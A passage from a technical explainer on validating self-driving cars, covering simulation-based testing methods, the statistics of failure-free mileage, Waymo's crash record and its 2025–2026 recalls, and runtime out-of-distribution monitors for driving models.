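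The main difficulty is therefore finding a good q. The ideal q would draw only failures, in proportion to their real frequency, but engineers can't write it down without the failure probability they are trying to estimate. Multilevel splitting approaches this ideal in stages. The program runs random scenarios, keeps the 10% with the smallest safety margin, makes new variations of them, and repeats. If the vehicle fails in the scenarios that remain after six stages, the failure probability is about 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If the samples within each stage were independent, estimating this probability with an error of 10% would take about 32,000 runs in total. In 2020, Sinha, O’Kelly and colleagues developed a more elaborate method that finds different types of failure and estimates their rate.

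Engineers can also reduce the number of simulation runs they need by predicting the results. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a statistical model to the completed runs and use it to choose the next ones. The model adds a source of error, because it can wrongly predict a pass with high confidence for conditions that nobody has simulated.

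### How well did the accelerated tests work?

Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole drives and claim that it makes testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. Most of the time, the surrounding cars behave like those in recorded traffic. At selected moments, a trained network makes one of them perform a dangerous manoeuvre with a certain probability. The method then weights each crash to correct for how much more often these manoeuvres occur in the test than in real traffic.

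Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train a network to cause crashes, because nearly every moment of a drive is uneventful. The researchers removed the uneventful moments (99.3% of all time steps in one experiment) from the training data. The network then learned to cause crashes, including one in which three cars surrounded the test vehicle.

The table compares the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

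| Test | Runs in natural traffic | Accelerated runs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

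The researchers checked the result for the 400-metre highway by simulating 234 million runs in natural traffic, which at the reported rate would include about 37 crashes. About three million accelerated runs produced some 10,000 crashes, and after weighting, the two crash rates agreed. This is good evidence that the method works, but 37 crashes determine a rate only to within about 27% (at 90% confidence), and the comparison of individual crash types uses even fewer.

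The evidence from the test tracks is weaker. There, a real car with open-source driving software reacted to virtual cars. Nobody drove 25 million natural tests for comparison, so that number must have been calculated from an estimated crash rate. If the 156 tests missed a type of crash, both the crash rate and the claimed acceleration are wrong.

Feng and colleagues varied only the moving vehicles and the shape of the road. Their results therefore apply to how a car responds to traffic, not to whether its cameras can detect a cyclist in fog. The researchers suggest adding weather from large driving datasets.

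### Metamorphic tests

Testing camera models is harder because engineers often have no correct answer to compare the output with. A metamorphic test avoids this by comparing the model's outputs for two related inputs. If an engineer adds rain to a road image, the steering angle should barely change:

|g(rainy image) − g(original image)| ≤ ε

The engineer has to choose the tolerance ε but doesn't need a correct steering angle for either image.

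In 2018 Yuchi Tian and colleagues applied this idea to three steering networks from a public competition. Their tool, DeepTest, added rain, fog and blur to road images and rotated, shifted and brightened them. Since several steering angles can be acceptable, they limited the squared error on an altered image to a fixed multiple of the network's average squared error on the originals. For example, if the typical error is 3° and the multiple is four, an altered image may produce an error of up to 6°. They found thousands of violations of this limit.

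Some violations are false alarms, because artificial rain does not always look like real rain. A network can also pass for the wrong reason. One that always steers straight ahead passes every test in which the output should stay the same, so engineers also need tests in which the output should change. The planner that Cercola and colleagues studied failed one of these, because its path barely changed when they turned a stopped car sideways.

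The same approach works for an airbag's support vector machine. Making a crash more severe should never change the decision from "fire" to "do not fire". If the model has too many inputs to plot, a program can test millions of pairs of crashes that differ only in severity.

### Neuron coverage

Engineers also want to know whether their tests have exercised enough of the model. The share of executed code can't show this for a neural network, so in 2017 Kexin Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. They found that ten random inputs could execute all of a network's code while activating only about a third of its units.

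The analogy between covering units in a network and covering lines of code is weak. Each line of ordinary code has a purpose, and tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never run. A network's behaviour depends on combinations of units, which have no separate purposes. The network that limits a command to 0.5, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), has two units. A single test at x = 1 activates both and gives 100% coverage, but doesn't show what the network does at x = 0.3.

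Experiments support this criticism. In 2019 Zenan Li and colleagues found little connection between coverage and the number of misclassified images in ordinary test sets. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to raise neuron coverage, and these tests exposed fewer faults, looked less natural and led the network to favour certain outputs. A high coverage score is therefore poor evidence of safety, though a low one may still show that a test set is very narrow.

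Coverage is even less useful for a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel. Engineers could reach full coverage by testing the model on its own support vectors, without testing how it behaves on inputs far from the training data.

### What does a search without failures show?

If engineers draw scenarios at random and find no failure, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit on the failure rate. A directed search that finds no failure gives no such limit, because its scenarios aren't a random sample. The search may have found nothing because the vehicle is safe, because the search program got stuck, or because the engineers left the dangerous quantity out of the scenario.

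Engineers can measure how well a search finds faults by planting some in the software. For example, they might make ten faulty versions, some that brake late and others whose detector ignores motorcycles in certain lanes. If the search finds only six of the ten faults, its failure to find any in the real version is only weak evidence that there are none. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones.

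Engineers can also measure how evenly the tests fill the range of possible scenarios. In the cut-in example, a grid of 100 by 100 puts every scenario within 0.23 metres and 0.08 m/s of a tested one. According to the formula for the smallest gap, a difference that small changes the margin by less than half a metre, so if every tested margin is at least half a metre, the car passes in the entire range. This argument works because the formula limits how quickly the margin can change. Such a limit is usually unknown for a large neural network, and no set of tests comes close to covering 10¹⁵² possible sequences.

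### Learned simulators and realism

Conventional simulators draw the scene from three-dimensional models that artists and programmers built. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained on recorded drives to predict what the sensors will measure next, given the recent past and the car's commands. In 2025 the British company Wayve described GAIA-2, which generates video for several cameras and lets engineers control the car's movement, other road users and the weather. In 2026 Waymo described a world model that produces lidar data as well as images.

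World models trained on recorded drives can create realistic versions of scenes that would take months to build by hand. But the recordings contain few crashes, so a world model has little data on what a skidding lorry looks like. Directed search makes errors in the generated scenes a bigger problem. If a pedestrian vanishes for a second in one scene in 10,000, random tests will hardly be affected, but a program that looks for failures may find exactly those scenes. Engineers then have to check whether each failure comes from the car or from the simulator.

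One measure of realism compares simulated traffic with recordings. In a public challenge that Waymo started in 2023, a simulator receives about a second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The score depends on how probable the recorded speeds, distances and road positions are, given the range of values in those versions. This tests ordinary traffic well, but if dangerous cut-ins are rare in the recordings, a simulator that never produces one loses almost no points.

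An error in these frequencies can matter more than an error in the pictures. Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with estimates from simulated natural traffic. If real drivers cut in dangerously three times as often as simulated ones, crashes of that type will be three times as common on the road as in the estimate, however many runs the engineers complete. With importance sampling, the engineers can correct such a mistake without repeating the runs, by putting the new frequencies into p and recalculating the weights.

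A more direct check is to repeat simulated tests with a real car, as Daniel Fremont and colleagues did on a test track in 2020. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the tests that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. There were few track tests, but the results suggest that simulation is useful for choosing which tests to run with a real car. They also suggest that passing in simulation is not enough, since about one in 15 of the tests that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track.

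### Does fixing each failure tune the car to the simulator?

If engineers add the failures found by a search to the training data, retesting the retrained model on those scenes is nearly worthless, because it has already learned from them. If they repeat this cycle of searching and retraining for months, the model may come to depend on peculiarities of the simulator, such as the unusually sharp outlines of simulated pedestrians. The search would then find fewer and fewer failures, even though the car had barely improved on the road.

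This objection is strongest for models that use camera images. If the car in the cut-in example brakes too late because it reacts too slowly, correcting the delay will help on any road. But if a network misses a simulated child, retraining may teach it to recognise real children or only that simulator's images of them.

Engineers can test whether retraining has taught a model something general by keeping a second simulator, with different graphics and traffic, that nobody uses for training. If retraining cuts the failure rate from 10% to 0.1% in the first simulator but only from 10% to 6% in the second, most of the improvement is specific to the first. Engineers can also keep whole types of scenario out of training. If a model retrained on cut-ins and crossing pedestrians has learned something general about braking, it should also do better with a cyclist who swerves around a parked car.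 Like any held-out test set, these reserved tests become less informative with repeated use, so engineers have to keep adding new scenarios, including reconstructions of failures found in service.

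## How much driving would show that the vehicle is safe?

Driving on public roads tests the whole vehicle in real traffic and weather, with real sensor readings, so engineers don't have to check the accuracy of a simulator. The same statistical methods apply whether a support vector machine or a neural network controls the vehicle. But serious accidents are rare, so a vehicle has to drive an enormous distance before the lack of them is much evidence that it is safe.

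### The distance without a failure

Suppose a vehicle fails at a constant rate of R per mile, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of driving n miles without a failure is then e^(−Rn). To claim with confidence C that the true rate is no higher than R, engineers need this chance to be at most 1 − C:

e^(−Rn) = 1 − C, so n = −ln(1 − C)/R

For 95% confidence, n is about 3/R, which is the 3/n rule with miles in place of test images.

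Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this formula to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven at the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a car does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would need 12.5 years to drive that far. Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes far longer, because it requires data from about a hundred fatal crashes.

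| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without an event to show a rate no higher | Miles to measure an equal rate to within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

A test that requires 275 million miles without a death is very strict. A car as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of passing. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe still fails about a quarter of the time. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to 435 million miles, and if two occur, it rises to 578 million.

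### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why this method is impractical for systems that must be much safer than a human driver. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA wrote about life-critical software such as an airliner's flight controls, for which a common target is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. The formula then requires three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. Running several independently written versions together doesn't avoid the problem, because engineers would first have to show how rarely the versions fail at the same moment, and that takes just as much testing.

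Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion by asking what a rational observer should believe after a successful test. Suppose the observer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then sees t hours without a failure. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible, the chance that the system survives another s hours is:

t/(t + s)

If s equals t, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing.

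An observer who already trusts the system can be more optimistic, but then the test adds very little to their confidence. Suppose the initial trust is equivalent to b hours of failure-free running, so that the expected failure rate after t hours of failure-free testing is 1/(b + t) per hour. To reach a rate of one in a billion after 10,000 hours of testing, b has to be 999,990,000.

Human driving is a much easier standard to test against than the aviation limit. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about one death in 3.7 million hours, some 270 times that limit. Testing in operation is therefore hopeless for an airliner's software but only very slow for a car's, and a large enough fleet can accumulate the hours needed.

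### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, now has such a fleet. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), citing the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, reports that the fleet had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding 2 million a week. At that pace, the total would have reached about 240 million by mid-November 2026. The real figure is probably well above that, because the fleet has more than doubled. NHTSA's notice of an investigation opened in October 2025, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), estimated the fleet at 2,000 vehicles, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) gives 4,488 for November 2026.

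The main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers comes from Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, who published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025. They found 85% fewer crashes with a serious injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 99%. The interval is wide because there were few such crashes. Among crashes with any injury, the reduction was 92% for those involving pedestrians and 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

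To get the human crash rate, Kusano and colleagues took police-reported crashes from the areas where Waymo operates, kept those on similar roads, and divided by the miles people drive there. Several choices can change the result, including whether to count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, whereas Waymo's record includes every crash that any of its cars was in. A fair benchmark therefore has to count vehicles, as theirs did. They also gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense streets have more crashes.

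The correction for unreported crashes is easier to dispute. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, while human drivers often don't call the police. NHTSA researchers have estimated that about 32% of injury crashes never enter police records. If the police record 2.7 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and Waymo's cars have 0.8, the reduction is 70% without the correction. The correction raises the human rate to about 4 and the reduction to 80%. Waymo does better either way, so an error in the correction would mainly change the size of its advantage.

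Critics object that the average human driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving a car with worn brakes. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly answers this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety equipment, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Because liability claims depend on who was to blame, the comparison treats a Waymo that was hit from behind differently from one that caused the crash.

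Waymo's more recent figures have not gone through peer review. NPR reported in December 2025 that the company claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* also reports a claim of 80% fewer crashes with any injury. NPR mentions supporting analyses in Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI. These analyses are not fully independent of each other, because the journalist Timothy B. Lee writes the newsletter and has also published his reviews of Waymo's crashes in Ars Technica.

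The evidence that Waymo's cars do better than human drivers seems strong for injuries, at least on the city streets where researchers compared them, but is much weaker for deaths. Waymo's cars were in at least two fatal crashes in 2025, and in both another road user ran into the Waymo. A benchmark that counts every involved vehicle has to include such crashes, so Waymo can no longer use the 275-million-mile test.

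### What a software update does to the record

The formula assumes that R stays constant, but Waymo changes its software every few weeks. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles because of a fault that appeared in one release. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own account, since manufacturers write the details of US recalls themselves.

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing priority vehicles such as buses. It had been in the software for some time without causing the fault. In the release of 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users intend to do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they might be in its way and drove on while its red lights were still flashing. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September.

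All of the first 100 million miles came before this release, so they could not have revealed the fault. The peer-reviewed study's data end even earlier and cover driving on surface streets with software that Waymo has since replaced many times. Waymo did not open its freeway service to the public until November 2025.

One strict response is to count only the miles driven with the current release. The faulty release ran on most of the fleet for about seven weeks before Waymo began to replace it, covering roughly 14 million miles at 2 million a week. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the death rate was below 21 per 100 million miles, about 20 times the human rate. To drive the full 275 million miles at that pace, Waymo would have to leave its software unchanged, including known faults, for 2.6 years.

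Few engineers would discard all the miles driven before a software update, because most updates change only a small part of the software. But those miles are evidence for the new version's safety only to the extent that there is evidence the update did no harm. If an update has a 95% chance of leaving the crash rate unchanged and a 5% chance of making crashes ten times as common, the expected crash rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45 times the old one. Driving another hundred million miles with the old version would not reduce the extra 45%, since all of it comes from doubt about the update.

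Companies can also release an update gradually. If a tenth of the fleet drives the new version for a week, those vehicles cover 200,000 miles, which is enough to find most faults that occur once every 50,000 miles. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the school-bus fault, or about one per 1.2 million miles. A trial of 200,000 miles would have had about a 15% chance of producing even one such citation.

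After retraining a support vector machine, engineers can sometimes still count all the driving done before the retraining. If every new training example already lies on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin, retraining with the same settings returns the same classifier. Engineers can confirm this by comparing the support vectors and their weights. Retraining a neural network on a few extra images usually changes nearly all of its weights, so engineers have to test for changes in behaviour.

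### School buses after the fix

Waymo's engineers identified the fault that led its vehicles to pass school buses illegally in October 2025, and sent a correction to all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company considered this sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes, one while a student was still in the road. BGR reports that at least five happened after the update that Waymo had described as a fix.

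More incidents followed in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, also began an inquiry. It has not yet determined a probable cause. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* gives the query's number as RQ26006. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as noting that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date.

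Waymo replied that its cars had received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools were closed for much of the summer and a car receives a citation only if a camera or a police officer records the violation. The later incidents may also have had a different cause from the one Waymo corrected, a question NHTSA wants to answer.

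### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. As a temporary remedy, it narrowed their operational design domain with new weather restrictions and map changes to make them less likely to meet a flooded fast road, but it did not change how they reacted to floodwater. In May the company had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

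The problem with freeway work zones took longer to develop. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events. Six occurred in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned work zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where people were working, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. It then recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software from 16 June and began returning them to freeways on 25 June.

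Waymo vehicles began entering closed freeway lanes again in the autumn. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that 11 did so after 1 October, including three near Burlingame, California, on 5 November. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the next day, another Waymo tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic. Around the same time, Waymo restricted its freeway driving to reduce encounters with closures. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes marked off with cones.

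On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state. Its reason, quoted by CBS News, was that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV pointed out that the new incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and the corrections made after May. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic. The company was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

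These events also contradict the assumption that failures are independent. The 13 in the June report happened on three days, with five on one day and seven on another. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake when they meet the same confusing row of cones, whereas human drivers will react in different ways. If the 13 events were independent, the true rate would be between 0.5 and 1.7 times the observed rate, with 95% confidence. If each day counts as a single event, the range widens to between 0.2 and 2.9 times.

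### Did the cars fail to see, or decide badly?

A test of the camera system can reveal failures of recognition but not of planning, so the difference matters for validation. Waymo's explanations point to both kinds of failure.

| Fault | Recognition | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, 2025 | Cars slowed or stopped for the bus | Cars wrongly predicted that they were in the way, then put moving ahead of waiting |
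| Flooded roads, 2026 | Cars detected the water | Cars slowed but did not stop |
| Work zones, Phoenix, April 2026 | Cars did not recognise the closure signs | No planning fault named |
| Work zones, Bay Area, May 2026 | Cars may have missed the work zone | Cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards |

Waymo joins the two explanations for the Bay Area with "and/or", so it is unclear how many of the seven cars recognised the work zone and entered it anyway. The November recall about directed traffic is also hard to classify. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. The sensors could not have detected the officer at that moment, but a human driver would have remembered the instruction.

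None of the three recall reports identifies a learned model as the cause, and all three leave the field for describing the cause blank. Waymo has published research on neural networks that predict how other road users will move, so the prediction method that changed in August 2025 may well have used such a network, but the report doesn't confirm this. The recalls don't prove that neural networks failed, since a badly ordered list of handwritten priorities could have produced the same behaviour.

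The school-bus fault is surprising because "stay stopped while the red lights are flashing" is a clear rule once the car has detected the lights. Engineers could have tested it in simulation by stopping the car behind a bus and varying everything except the lights. They may have done so before the August release, but if they did, the tests missed the case in which the software classified the car as blocking the bus.

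### A low average and a repeated failure

A dangerous situation barely affects the average crash rate if it is rare enough. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles and a driverless car has 0.8, a reduction of 80%. Suppose also that one mile in 20,000 is in a closed freeway lane, where the car has 400 injury crashes per million miles, a hundred times the human average. This adds 400/20,000, or 0.02, crashes per million miles to the car's overall rate. The reduction falls from 80% to 79.5%, a change too small to notice in the crash record.

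The actual effect on the crash record was even smaller, because Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus cases it linked to the 2025 fault or in the closed freeway lanes. But a small number of violations without a collision is weak evidence that such violations are harmless. Even if none of the 19 violations in Austin caused a collision, the chance of a collision per violation could be as high as 15%, by the same reasoning as for a test without errors.

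When a fleet grows, a failure can also happen more often each year even as it becomes rarer per mile. The Los Angeles Times article *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* reports that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled last year, although the company's crash rate per mile was falling. Crashes would triple, for example, if the fleet drove five times as far at 60% of its old crash rate.

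An average also does not show who is at risk. These cars may make most people on the road safer while putting a road worker behind a row of cones in more danger. Before approving the June and December recalls, Waymo's safety board reviewed how its cars behaved in these situations, and it also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. That is a better comparison than the overall crash rate. But the recall report does not include the number of stopped buses the cars met, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the cars failed.

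The same formula gives the number of encounters needed to check a repair. If cars used to enter one in every 1,000 closed lanes they passed, engineers need about 3,000 passes without an entry to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. California's DMV will lift its restriction once Waymo demonstrates that its cars can detect and respond to work zones and emergency vehicles. The company is continuing its freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel, and those tests will need to include many different closures for the passes to count as independent.

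## Can the vehicle notice that its model is out of its depth?

A driverless car can sometimes avoid an accident in a situation its model can't handle, provided its runtime monitor raises an alarm in time and the car has a safer fallback, such as stopping or handing over to a simpler controller.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three groups by what they check. The first group checks that the vehicle is inside its operational design domain, for instance by comparing its position with a permitted range. The second checks whether the input resembles the training data. The third checks the model's internal activity or output for signs of an error. These checks can give different results, because a model may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and get a familiar one wrong.

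### Scores for unfamiliar inputs

A one-class support vector machine learns from familiar examples only. Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, include it among the methods they compare. Its training problem is:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σᵢ ξᵢ − ρ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

A one-class support vector machine finds the surface that separates the training examples from the origin by the widest margin in the kernel's feature space. The parameter ν limits the share of training examples that may fall on the wrong side, so ν = 0.01 allows at most 1%. A new input x gets the score w·φ(x) − ρ, where φ maps x into the feature space and w and ρ define the surface. A negative score marks the input as unfamiliar.

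The two training examples from scikit-learn, (0, 0) and (1, 1), show how this method differs from an ordinary SVM. With a Gaussian kernel and γ = 1, each example gets a weight of 0.5, and ρ is about 0.57. The point halfway between them scores +0.04, so it counts as familiar. The distant point (5, 5), which the ordinary SVM classified as positive, scores −0.57 and triggers an alarm. The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs lie far from the training examples in the measurements the engineers chose. If those measurements are brightness and edge strength, it can't detect a new kind of vehicle that leaves both unchanged.

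Raw camera images are hard to compare pixel by pixel, so engineers usually compare features, the numbers that a network computes in its inner layers. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, describe a score that measures the distance from a new image's features to those of its fifth-nearest training image. Keser and colleagues also test a cheaper one, which compares the new features f with the average training features f̄:

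score = f·f̄ / (‖f‖ ‖f̄‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Both scores depend on the network giving unusual objects unusual features. But a network that has learned only to separate pedestrians from background may give a sofa and bare road similar features. To reduce this risk, Keser and colleagues take their features from large networks that others trained on very varied images. They report that these features, combined with an estimate of how common they are in the training data, identify unfamiliar driving images better than existing methods.

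Engineers can get another score by training several networks on the same data with different random seeds and measuring the spread of their outputs. If five networks give steering angles of 1.9°, 2.0°, 2.0°, 2.0° and 2.1°, the standard deviation is 0.07°. If they give −5°, 0°, 2°, 4° and 8°, it is 4.8°, and the monitor raises an alarm. This method assumes that networks disagree wherever the data don't determine the answer. The 50 image networks of D'Amour and colleagues support that assumption, since they disagreed far more often on photographs of objects in unusual settings than on ordinary ones. However, networks that have all learned the same spurious cue will make the same mistake, so the spread will stay small. SVMs trained on the same data with the same settings always agree, so engineers have to vary one or the other.

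Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, can turn any of these scores into an alarm with a limited false-alarm rate. Suppose the engineers calculate the score for 999 familiar images that they did not use in training. For a new image, they count how many of the 999 are at least as unusual. If k of them are, they calculate:

p = (k + 1)/1,000

The monitor raises an alarm when p is 0.01 or less, which means at most nine of the 999 are as unusual as the new image. A familiar image is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it triggers an alarm at most 1% of the time.

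Engineers also use conformal prediction to attach a margin of error to an output. For a network that estimates the distance to the car ahead, the score is the size of its error. If the 950th smallest of the 999 errors is 1.8 metres, the true distance will be within 1.8 metres of the estimate for at least 95% of new images. Both guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that the new image and the 999 earlier ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is true of independent draws from one distribution, but not when the new image comes from a different distribution. The margin of 1.8 metres may therefore be wrong when the car meets something new, and the limit on false alarms does not guarantee how many unfamiliar images the monitor will detect.

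### Why no detector works for every shift

The training data contain no examples of unfamiliar inputs, so every detector has to make assumptions about what they will look like. Two cities could have identical training recordings, none of which shows a tunnel with orange lighting. In one city, such tunnels might be a rare part of the driving that the recordings represent, while in the other they belong to a new road that the recordings don't represent. A detector trained on these recordings would treat an orange-lit tunnel the same way in both cities, so it would be wrong in one of them.

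Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved several theorems of this kind in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* Their longer version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), shows that detection fails in general when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, and can fail even when they don't. For ordinary fully connected networks, they prove that detectors can learn to separate all non-overlapping cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The number of possible camera images is finite, but it has hundreds of thousands of digits, so the result is little help in practice. They conclude that engineers should not expect one detector to work everywhere.

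Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They prove that detection is learnable if a minimum distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest, much as the nearest-neighbour score does. With good features, a sofa on the road might be far enough from familiar inputs, but fog thickens gradually, so no gap separates familiar fog from unfamiliar fog. Detection can also require too much data. If the minimum distance is a tenth of the width of the familiar region and there are 20 features, covering the region could take on the order of 10²⁰ examples.

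### About 10,100 alarms, 95 of them genuine

A detector with a good detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because unfamiliar frames are rare. Suppose 100 out of a million camera frames are unfamiliar. A detector that catches 95% of them raises 95 genuine alarms. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 frames, it raises 9,999 false alarms. Fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 10,100 alarms is then genuine.

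At 10 frames a second, the car would raise an alarm every ten seconds on average, too often to brake each time. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 1% to about 0.01%.

Common measures of detector quality can hide this problem. Keser and colleagues, for example, use FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images that the monitor accepts when its threshold lets through 95% of familiar ones. A monitor with a perfect FPR95 of zero can still raise false alarms on 5% of familiar images, which would be about 50,000 in this example.

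*Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) tests a monitor for a network that predicts where other road users will go. The monitor compares the network's predictions with what the road users then do. On real traffic recordings from ApolloScape, NGSIM and nuScenes, it scored unfamiliar moments higher than familiar ones 93% of the time with one prediction network and 95% with another. But averaged over all detection rates, only about 11% of its alarms were genuine with the first network and 20% with the second, though both percentages are more than twice those of the best older method in the comparison. The researchers created the unfamiliar moments by altering recorded movements to make the predictions worse, so real surprises may be easier or harder to detect.

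### Adding up evidence over time

A monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more than one suspicious frame. In the example, suppose the 100 unfamiliar frames come from five encounters of 20 frames each, and the car reacts only to three alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent, the probability of three in a row is 0.01³, so the million frames will contain about one such run. The monitor will almost certainly detect all five encounters, because each gives it many chances. Waiting for the third alarm delays the reaction by at least 0.2 seconds at 10 frames a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 3 metres in that time.

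False alarms are rarely independent in practice, because conditions such as low sun on a wet road can look unusual for many frames in a row. If the 9,999 false alarms also come in runs of 20, the car will react to about 500 of these runs and only five genuine encounters. Averaging then barely improves the proportion of alarms that are genuine.

The CUSUM method, short for cumulative sum, weighs each observation by how strongly it points to trouble:

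Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(g(εₜ)/f(εₜ)))

Here εₜ is the observation at step t, and f and g give its probability in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, respectively. In the example, an alarm on a single frame is 95 times as likely if the frame is unfamiliar, so it adds ln 95, or about 4.6, to the total. A frame without an alarm subtracts about 3.0. If the car reacts when the total reaches 9, two alarms in a row are enough, and so are three alarms in four frames. The total never falls below zero, so a long drive without alarms doesn't delay the next reaction.

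Guo and Su found that prediction errors are small in simple traffic and large in complicated traffic. A single alarm threshold is therefore either too slow to detect problems in simple traffic or too sensitive in complicated traffic. Their monitor estimates which kind of traffic the car is in and adjusts the threshold. In simulated sequences that switched between the two, it cut the detection delay from 18.7 to 11.2 steps and increased the time between false alarms from about 1,200 steps to 2,200. At ten steps a second, that is a delay of 1.1 seconds and a false alarm every 3.7 minutes. The monitor takes 5.1 milliseconds of computing per step, compared with 38.7 for an ensemble of networks.

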